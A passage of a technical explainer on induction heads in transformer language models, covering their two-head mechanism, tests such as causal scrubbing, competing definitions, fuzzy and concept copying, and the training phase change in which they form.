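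Olsson and colleagues reported signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position embeddings to the residual stream. The earlier head attends from the current token to previous copies of the same token and copies their position embeddings. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends to the token there. In the example, the first head would attend from the final "urs" to the "urs" at position 4 and copy that position's embedding. The second head would turn this into a query for position 5, where "ley" is.

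The shift is simple if the embeddings are sinusoidal. Suppose two coordinates encode position *p* as (cos *ωp*, sin *ωp*). Rotating this pair through an angle *ω* turns the code for position 4 into the code for position 5, and a weight matrix can perform the rotation. The dot product of the rotated query with the code for position *j* is cos(*ω*(5 − *j*)), which is largest at *j* = 5. With only one frequency, this maximum would repeat at regular intervals, but combining several frequencies can single out one position.

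Elhage and colleagues' models could not use this route because position never entered their residual stream, so no OV circuit could copy it. GPT-2 seems to have the necessary parts. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. But Olsson and colleagues described the route in one paragraph without data, and the presence of suitable first-layer heads does not show that induction heads depend on them.

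### Checking the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the heads' behaviour in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" and "Potters" recur. A single famous paragraph is weak evidence, and in ordinary English a head might use learned statistics about which words go together to pick out likely continuations. So they drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The text had no grammar or familiar phrases, yet the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. This ruled out the kind of copying found in one-layer models, which relies on learned statistics about what plausibly comes next.

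The researchers also ran a separate test on the weights. If the theory is right, the OV circuit should copy and the matrix *W* in the induction term should match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the researchers plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both were positive. They had originally picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, which could have made the result circular. They argued that it did not, because strong composition need not be positive and implies nothing about the OV circuit.

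The measurement behind that selection later turned out to contain an error. To measure K-composition between a first-layer head *h₁* and a second-layer head *h₂*, they had intended to compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript *F*, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the first head writes only to directions that the second head ignores. It cannot exceed 1, as *Formalizing composition* explains, but realistic scores are much lower. Two heads that used the same 64 directions equally would score 0.125, and random matrices in a residual stream of 768 dimensions would score about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted this random baseline, and their diagram then showed only one significant kind of composition, K-composition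 between a single first-layer head and the induction heads.

In a correction that appears beside a February 2023 summary of later research, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, traced the error to a software library. To save time, the library moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other before taking the norm. This is harmless for a trace or for non-zero eigenvalues but not for a Frobenius norm. For example, let

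$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then *AB* is zero, while *BA* equals *A* and has norm 1. The faulty score measured how much an induction head's query draws on the subspace that the previous-token head moved information into. An induction head should score highly on this, so the diagram highlighted induction and hid other composition.

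The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The researchers had presented this model as an example of the simplest possible circuit, but its circuit is slightly more complex.

The error also weakens their answer about circularity, because the score that selected the heads was already sensitive to whether queries and shifted keys used the same subspace. The answer still partly holds, because reversing the sign of the query weights would make every positive eigenvalue of *W* negative without changing any norm. The faulty score therefore could not have guaranteed the positive signs that the researchers found.

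Scherlis tested the two heads in Redwood's two-layer attention-only models, which reliably formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. Attending to START and to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches recovered about 65% for the induction head.

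Adding matches of the form [A][B][C] ... [A][B] → [C] recovered another 10 percentage points. Longer matches help when a token has had several continuations. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "bursar", split into "b", "urs" and "ar". After a new "D" and "urs", a one-token match gives "ley" and "ar" equal scores. If matching the "D" as well adds 3 to the score, "ley" receives about 20 times as much attention as "ar". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads specialise in long prefixes and others in short ones, which helps explain why models have so many heads that seem redundant.

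### Causal scrubbing

Scherlis replaced one attention pattern at a time and left the rest of the model intact. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a more demanding test. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations do not matter, so researchers can replace them with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

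Redwood applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The test texts ended in tokens after which induction is particularly useful, but Redwood did not check whether it helped in each text. The normal loss on these texts was 0.160. When the induction heads received one text and the rest of the model received another, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 measures what the induction heads contribute, and Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of the gap it recovered.

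In the simple two-head account, an induction head's values come only from the embedding of the attended token, its queries only from the embedding of the current token, and its keys only from the previous token by way of the previous-token head. Testing these claims separately recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the gap, respectively. Testing them together recovered 35%, which leaves the loss at about 0.194. The result did not surprise Redwood or the researchers who wrote the induction heads paper, some of whom had guessed roughly the right figures beforehand.

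Redwood then relaxed the account in stages to find out what it had left out:

| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
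| 3. Also leaves the previous-token and same-token heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Like 2, but treats same-token heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Like 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement addresses a side effect of the first layer, where many heads attend partly to the current position. This alters the token's representation predictably, and the induction heads' weights can take the change into account. The simple account removed this change, and restoring it raised the figure for the queries from 51% to 76%. The second refinement allows for longer matches and for the possibility that induction is stronger after some tokens than others.

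The third refinement concerns first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. When such a head attends from "Democratic" to earlier copies of "Democratic", it produces nearly the same output as if it had attended only to its own position, because the embeddings are identical. Its attention pattern still varies from text to text, so replacing the pattern with one from another text hurts performance. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched recovered 91% in total but made the hypothesis less specific. The fourth version replaced the same-token heads with idealised ones that attend only to the current position and still recovered 86%.

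The 89% figure in the introduction to Redwood's write-up comes from a fifth version in an appendix. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it tends to skip the apostrophe and attend from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually around quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". A rough rule for these exceptions raised the total from 86% to 89%.

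In every row, the combined figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Each simplification seems to independently remove a share of the heads' benefit, which would explain why combining three moderately good approximations gives a poor one.

Olsson and colleagues had described the earlier work as "a near-complete account" of how one- and two-layer attention-only models function. A score of 35% is hard to reconcile with that description, even considering that Redwood studied its own model. The corrected composition diagram is further evidence against it, because it shows that induction heads in Anthropic's model also use more than the previous token.

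Every refined version of the algorithm still has a shifted key, a match and a copy. The refinements mostly added detail about how the heads make the match: how the first layer transforms a token, how many tokens the head compares, and when the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern. Elhage and colleagues had called K-composition with a previous-token head the minimal way to build an induction head, and had said that other ways could be more complicated. So the evidence supports the two-head account as a description of the central mechanism, but predictions of what these heads contribute to the loss would be badly wrong if they relied on that account alone.

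A higher recovered percentage is better only if the hypotheses being compared are equally specific, because a hypothesis that leaves the whole model untouched would recover 100% and explain nothing. The percentage can also be negative or exceed 100%, and averaging over many texts can hide errors that cancel out. Redwood chose tokens that favour induction, and the percentage was lower across all tokens. The researchers also thought the heads probably did some things other than induction.

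Later tests also gave mixed results. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to test whether a behaviour depends on a particular set of paths through a network, and used it to refine the explanation of induction heads again. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* set three statistical tests that an ideal circuit should pass, and the induction circuit passed two of them.

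### The same match in a larger model

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They broke the residual stream into features, directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and expressed each attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key features. They gave the model a text that mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", which it completed with "Sue". One strong contribution to the attention score came from a feature for "Mary" in the query and a feature for "token after 'Mary'" in the key, as the two-head account predicts.

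Other matches also contributed. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle appeared in both the query and the key and raised the score independently, and the heads also tended to attend to names in general. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of the relevant heads (roughly 3–10% of the model's heads) on a similar text about "Aunt Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The first step was also less mechanical than in the small models, because the heads that carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally" did not appear to rely on position alone. Their attention scores came mostly from a first name matching a title before it, though Kamath and colleagues did not examine the role of position.

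Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that the match need not involve a repeated token. One head in the same model attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". Its query represented the vowel sound at the end of the current line, and its key represented a line break after a similar sound. As in a simpler induction head, the key described what came before the attended position, but it encoded a sound instead of a token. The OV circuit still copied the attended token, so attending to a line break raised the probability of a line break.

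## What counts as an induction head

The term "induction head" has had two meanings. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined it by mechanism, as a head that matches the current token against keys shifted by a previous-token head and then copies the token it attends to. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues redefined it by what a head does on a test input, and most later studies use their definition. A head can pass the test without using the mechanism, so the meaning of any claim about induction heads depends on which definition is used.

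### From mechanism to behaviour

Olsson and colleagues conceded that the original usage had been vague. Researchers on the earlier project had found that certain behaviours and mechanisms tended to occur together, and had called the heads that showed them induction heads. This worked for a two-layer attention-only model, but the new paper covered models with MLP layers and up to 13 billion parameters, and the weights of such models are much harder to analyse.

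"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses a new, narrow definition of induction heads, based only on literal copying. It does so partly because it argues that these heads do more than copy literal sequences, and a broader definition would have assumed that conclusion. The paper therefore treats any wider abilities, and the link to the known mechanism, as claims it still has to demonstrate.

Under the 2022 definition, an induction head does both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

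Each property has its own score, averaged over 10 sequences. The prefix-matching test repeats 25 random tokens four times after a start token and measures how much attention each token gives to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. The copying test uses 25 random tokens, converts the head's output directly into logits, and compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all the tokens in the sequence. The copying score runs from −1, when the head raises only the other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's. A head can score high on copying whether or not it attends to tokens that followed a match, so identifying an induction head requires both scores.

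In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures computed from the weights. For example, prefix matching correlated with the sum of the eigenvalues of *W*, the matrix that compares the current token with the one before each earlier position. This agreement is the main link between the two definitions, but Olsson and colleagues could not check it in models with MLPs. Scores also formed a continuum, and the heads that qualified as induction heads stood out less sharply in the large models than in the small ones.

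Anyone can apply the behavioural definition without analysing weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported using it to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families.

### The modern induction score

Many later studies simplify the test further. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens, *r*₁ to *r*₅₀, repeat them as *r*′₁ to *r*′₅₀, and measure only attention:

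$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here *a* is the attention weight that a token in the second copy gives to the token after its first occurrence. For the last token, this is the first token of the second copy. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 1,000 sequences. A perfect induction pattern scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

This formula leaves out copying. A head that attended to the right token but lowered its logit would still get a perfect score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a probe for prefix matching alone was worse at identifying those examples than a probe that included what the head writes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required both prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024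 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met both criteria. The study tested whether its "opinion heads", which respond to a cue that names an answer, were induction heads. None of the top ten met both criteria, and none showed any sign of copying.

Researchers also use different cut-offs. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads, which always yields about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads, regardless of how many perform induction. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) includes heads scoring above 0.3, excludes those below 0.1, and decides the rest by where the ranked scores level off.

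*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts only heads that score above 0.3. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads when tested on sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a separate copying component had only 4 but copied better, so the count alone doesn't reliably indicate how well a model copies.

### Where the two definitions come apart

Heads that use the two-head mechanism will pass the behavioural test, but heads that work in other ways may pass it too. A head might use position embeddings, as some heads in GPT-2 seem to, or combine the outputs of many earlier heads and MLPs. Redwood Research found that even in two-layer models, the simple two-head account left out a substantial part of what induction heads do. A high test score therefore gives little information about how a head deep inside a large model works.

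Researchers have worked out how induction heads operate in small attention-only models. In large models, heads identified as induction heads by their behaviour may account for most in-context learning. These two results don't establish how most in-context learning in large models works, because heads that share the name may not share the mechanism.

| Claim | Definition it relies on | Main evidence |
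|---|---|---|
| A previous-token head supplies the shifted keys | Mechanism | Small attention-only models |
| The weights match identical tokens and copy them | Mechanism | Small attention-only models |
| Induction heads occur in large models | Behaviour | Scores on repeated random tokens |
| Induction heads can also translate or match categories | Behaviour | A few heads in a large model |
| Induction heads may drive most in-context learning | Behaviour | In 2022, causal tests in small models only |

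Random tokens cause a separate problem. They remove every clue except repetition, so a head that normally does something more elaborate may perform induction because nothing else is possible. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that prefix-matching scores had similar distributions across heads on random and well-formed input. This suggests that random tokens do not greatly distort the scores, but it does not show what else those heads do.

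Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend when the model reads novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", such as the first token, where heads attend when they have nothing to contribute. Of the rest, just 1.7% went to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. Most heads mixed several operations, and the median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common one. A few were much more specialised, including one that gave about half of its attention to tokens that followed a match. A token received 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance if it followed a one-token match, and 3.8 times as much if it followed a two-token match.

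These figures show that induction is a small part of what attention does in ordinary prose. A small share of attention can still have a large effect on predictions, but Oskin did not remove any heads to measure that effect.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues tested how far the behavioural definition reaches by examining three heads in their largest model:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
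|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head behaved as the definition suggests. When the model read the opening of a Harry Potter novel and then the first few sentences again, the head predicted the recurring names, the phrase "a small son" and then the repeated sentences. Each time, it attended to where the words had appeared before.

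The researchers tested the translation head on a sentence about a temple in English, French and German. In each translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. Its attention jumped around because the languages order their words differently and split them into different numbers of tokens. The head did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

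This head is the least certain fit to the definition. With 25 tokens in the test, a head that raised logits at random should score near −1, so this head's copying score of 0.20 indicates real copying, though much weaker than the literal copier's. The score does not mean that the head copies 20% of the time.

The pattern-matching head read lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on the categories of both words:

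| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

At each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. After "January bird", for instance, it attended mainly to "April fish" and largely ignored "grey bird". To do this, the head must use information about both words that earlier components have brought to the colon. Every label follows a colon, so a head that matched only the current token would treat all the earlier labels alike, and about a quarter of them would be correct.

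The three heads are examples, not a random sample. Olsson and colleagues considered them evidence only that induction heads could plausibly support much of in-context learning, and they had not worked out how any of the three operates.

### From literal to fuzzy induction

From these examples, Olsson and colleagues proposed a broader rule, [A\*][B\*] ... [A] → [B], in which A\* and B\* resemble A and B but need not be the same tokens. In translation, A and A\* could be the same word in two languages. The head would attend to an earlier context similar to the current one and predict something similar to what followed it. They compared this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts the outcome for a new case from the most similar known case.

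The argument for one mechanism is that none of the steps in literal induction (shifting information by one place, matching it, and copying what follows) requires exact token identities. If earlier layers represent the English and French words for "temple" in similar ways, a head that matches similar vectors will match those words too. Literal copying would then be a special case of the same mechanism, in which the matched tokens are identical.

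Olsson and colleagues also suggested that the head might instead copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly and behave more abstractly when it reads the outputs of earlier layers. They could not tell which explanation was right.

A head that matches both literally and fuzzily may not use one mechanism for both, because a head can have unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps track the width of a line of text, but also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write unrelated results in separate directions. To establish convincingly that there is one mechanism, researchers would have to show that literal and fuzzy matches use the same comparison of queries and keys and the same copying step, and that disabling the shared part disrupts both.

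### Matching features instead of tokens

The feature-based method of Kamath and colleagues makes part of this test possible. If *v_f* is the direction of feature *f*, and *a_f*(*i*) is how strongly that feature is active at position *i*, then the attention score from position *i* to position *j* is, up to scaling,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{remaining terms}$$

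The remaining terms include biases and anything the features don't capture. In literal induction, the largest term pairs a query feature for "the current token is X" with a key feature for "the token after X". In fuzzy induction, the features might represent something other than token identity, such as a sound, a category or a family relationship.

The poetry head that linked "gleam" to the line break after "dream" fits this description. Luger and colleagues found that it also performed ordinary induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that had followed "I'm" earlier. Even for the rhyme, only the matching was fuzzy, and the copying was exact.

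In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contribution from pairing "Mary" in the query with the aunt-or-uncle feature in the key. The heads were therefore combining literal and abstract matches by making at least two separate comparisons and adding the results. This falls between the explanations that Olsson and colleagues proposed, because the comparisons differ but lead to the same copying step.

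The "Aunt Sally" experiment also gave causal evidence that a repetition that looks literal can depend on an abstract match. The researchers had to intervene on many heads, and they suspected that later heads were compensating for the changed ones. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. They cautioned that their labels describe what the heads did on one prompt, and that the same heads probably do other things on other prompts.

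Oskin's results from ordinary prose suggest that heads also use meaning to choose between literal matches. Oskin identified 16 heads that were good at picking which earlier occurrence of the current token the model should continue from, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens. Where the heads were right and the rule was wrong, about four-fifths of the heads' choices shared no preceding token with the current context. They often came from the same scene or concerned the same character. These cases favour short matches because the rule always picks the longest one, so they do not show how often heads choose by meaning overall.

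Fuzzy matching may also have a limited range. The models that Oskin tested answered correctly about nine times in ten when a question named an item mentioned far back in a text. When the question only described the item, they were just as accurate if the item was about a thousand tokens back, but almost always failed if it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back. Oskin tested whole models, so the failure may not come from their induction heads.

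Broadening the definition makes the term less specific. Luger and colleagues examined another head, first noticed for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. It matches "about to give relevant content" in the query with "relevant content" in the key, then copies that content. It does much the same in dialogue and sentiment classification. If this counts as fuzzy induction, the term covers almost any head that looks something up and repeats it. But the usual induction score, which checks only for repeated tokens, would miss most of these cases.

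### Copying words instead of tokens

The copying step can also be fuzzy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once even when the tokenizer has split it. In their test, random tokens come before a word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appear again, followed by "w", and the model should predict "ax". In a corrupted version, the first half contains different random tokens, so there is nothing to copy.

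The researchers took one head's output from the last random token before the second "w" in the intact prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. They then measured the change in the probability of "ax". Averaged over a set *C* of 1,024 words and names, each with tokens *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the head's concept-copying score is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{head output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no change})\right]$$

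Suppose a word is split into tokens, starting with "w" and "ax". A head that copies only the next token would help predict "w". If it also helps predict "ax", two tokens ahead, it may be carrying the whole word. To score token copying, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, heads' token-copying and concept-copying scores were uncorrelated, and the top heads on each list hardly overlapped. The two types of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attended to "window" and concept-copying heads attended to "ane". A one-place shift cannot explain why concept-copying heads attended to "ane", because the token before it is "p", not the token before "windowpane".

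Feucht and colleagues next replaced the output of each group of heads with its average, using lists of ten words that the model had to copy or transform. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Without concept-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Mostly survives |

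The model could still copy English words after either intervention because it could use either route. Without its top 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it had been repeating exactly, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The concept-copying heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model often translated the Spanish word into Chinese. Moving the outputs of function vector heads, which encode the task, changed the language but kept the meaning.

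These results count against the idea that the same heads generally handle both literal and fuzzy copying, but the division is incomplete. The division was weaker for single-token words, and removing token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept-copying heads had been strong token copiers earlier in training. The third-strongest token copier in Llama-2-7B also attended to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggested that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

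Concept-copying heads do not fit either of the older definitions well. They need more than the simple two-head mechanism, and the standard test contains no words for them to copy. But one such head in Llama-2-7B scored about 0.20 for attention to the next random token, on a version of the test that weights attention by the size of the value vectors. It would count as an ordinary induction head with a cut-off of 0.1 but not with one of 0.3.

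## The phase change in training

Researchers can see when induction heads appear by saving copies of a model during training and running the behavioural test on each copy. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 models, from one-layer models trained for the purpose to a standard transformer with 13 billion parameters. In every standard model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the model also became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change and compared it to ice melting.

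### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues tracked the use of earlier text with the in-context learning score, which is the difference between a model's average loss at the 50th token of a text and its average loss at the 500th:

$$\text{score} = \bar{L}_{50} - \bar{L}_{500}$$

Their formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the score negative, though they also describe its size as a positive number. They averaged the score over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. Their choice of token positions was somewhat arbitrary. A text's language and document type are usually clear by the 50th token, so the score mostly leaves out the easy gains from identifying them.

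Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a score of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to correct tokens is *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Individual tokens may gain much more or much less. If earlier text helped with only one token in ten, those tokens would have to gain an average of 4 nats, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 55%.

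The score is a poor measure of a model's overall quality. After the phase change, it is about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicts tokens better at every position. Most of the larger model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and an advantage that is the same at both positions does not affect the score. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions and still found little difference between models.

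### What changes in the window

Before the phase change, the models scored less than 0.15 nats, a probability ratio of at most 1.16. The score then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues placed the rise between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was about 1–2% of training. For the small models, the training details later in the paper give a window of about 1–3 billion tokens. Those models trained on about 10 billion tokens in total, so the change, which the paper calls abrupt, took up around a fifth of their training.

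Early in training, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the phase change it kept falling at later tokens, which raised the score. The 500th token is a little over three doublings past the 50th, so a score of 0.4 means that the loss falls by about 0.12 nats each time the token position doubles, if the fall per doubling is steady.

Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, as some heads began attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the small attention-only models these heads were in the last layer, while in the 24- and 40-layer models most were in the first half of the network.

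The training loss also has a bump at this point, where it falls more steeply for a while and then levels off again. Everywhere else in training, the curve only gets flatter. The loss averages over so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic would make no visible difference, so a bump implies that a large share of predictions changed. In the small models, the loss first separates from that of a one-layer model at the bump.

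The one-layer models never formed induction heads, their in-context learning score stayed low, and their loss had no bump. This is expected from the two-head mechanism, which requires two layers, but one-layer models also differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

Olsson and colleagues defined the window by how quickly the in-context learning score was changing, then compared the other measurements with it. The agreement between the measurements is therefore a finding and does not follow from that definition.

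### Changes in individual predictions

The average loss does not show which predictions changed, so Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss of each saved copy of a model on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They treated each copy's losses as a vector. Two copies with similar vectors make similar predictions, even if their weights are very different.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted each copy along the top two directions, so that each model's training appeared as a path. The plot for the small models included 200 copies of each of 12 models. The paths of models with at least two layers turned sharply during the phase change, while those of one-layer models did not. The turn shows that predictions began to change in a new way, although two directions cannot capture everything that changes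 in a model.

To see what had changed, the researchers compared the model's predictions from before and after the phase change on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicted the "D" of "Dursley".

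Many kinds of learning could make a repeated name easier to predict. The new mistake is more informative than the improvement because a model that has begun to assume that earlier pairs will recur should also do worse when they don't. Olsson and colleagues treated the paragraph as an anecdote, but they also made a broader comparison using the 10,000 tokens. They found that removing an induction head tended to change a small model's predictions in the opposite direction to the phase change.

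### The smeared-key experiment

These observations show only that several things happened at about the same time. To test whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form and checked whether the improvement shifted too.

An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer because its key at each position has to describe the previous token. The modified architecture supplies this information directly, by mixing each key with the one before it:

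$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k^h_{j-1}$$

Here *k* is the ordinary key of head *h* at position *j*, and the head uses the "smeared" key *k̃* in its place. The model learns a number *α* for each head during training, and the function *σ* converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the keys unchanged, while a value of 0 replaces each key with the one from the previous position. The first token in a text always keeps its ordinary key.

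In the earlier example, "Mr Dursley was Durs", suppose that *σ*(*α*) is 0.1 and that the query from the final "urs" scores 5 against the ordinary key of an identical token and 0 against any other. The smeared key at "ley" is nine-tenths the key of "urs", so it scores 4.5, while the smeared key at the earlier "urs" scores 0.5. The head therefore attends to "ley", as an induction head should, without a previous-token head.

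If induction heads are the main cause of the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If they are one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

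This experiment gives stronger evidence than timing because the researchers changed one ingredient of induction and left the training data and schedule alone. If some event in the schedule had caused the improvement, the ordinary one-layer model should have improved too. The result also bears on whether the phase change is when models learn to combine layers in general, with induction as just one consequence. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, yet it improved once it had shifted keys.

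The experiment does not isolate induction completely. A shifted key lets a head attend to a position based on the token before it, and the head could use this for something other than matching and copying. Olsson and colleagues also presented smeared-key results only for models with one and two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models might well have other mechanisms.

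### Other explanations for the timing

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the timing varies between runs. All the models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual stretch of data could have affected them all at once. This is less likely because a second set of small models, trained only on books, went through a similar phase change, and because smeared keys shifted the change even though the data stayed the same.

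The training schedule is a less likely cause, but the paper is inconsistent about it. The paper reports that the window did not appear to match any scheduled change. According to its training details, however, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This overlaps with the small models' window of 1–3 billion tokens. The ordinary one-layer models had the same rising learning rate and no bump, which suggests that the rise alone did not cause it.

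The main weakness of the evidence for the large models is that few copies were saved during training. The researchers saved the small models every 50 updates, or about every 50 million tokens, but saved the large ones only 14 or 15 times, mostly after each doubling of the number of updates. For the four smallest of the large models, the relevant copies were saved at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. These measurements can show that the change happened within a doubling or two of training, but not whether it was a sudden jump or a steady rise within that interval.

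Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other heads that depend on earlier layers form at the same time. Larger models have more heads, so they have room for combinations that small models do not. Above some size, these other heads could contribute more to the improvement than induction heads do. The smeared-key experiment does not rule this out, because it shows that induction is enough to produce the change in a one-layer model, and other heads could still contribute in a 40-layer one.

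### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-based models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They repeated six of their training configurations with three random seeds each, and the point at which induction heads emerged varied little between seeds.

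To locate that point, they followed the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the model, fitted three straight lines to its course, and took the corner where the score starts to climb. They also analysed six models from the public Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Two settings were enough to predict the result: the batch size *B*, which is the number of text sequences in each update, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. If *U* is the number of updates before induction heads emerge and *N* is the number of tokens, then

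$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

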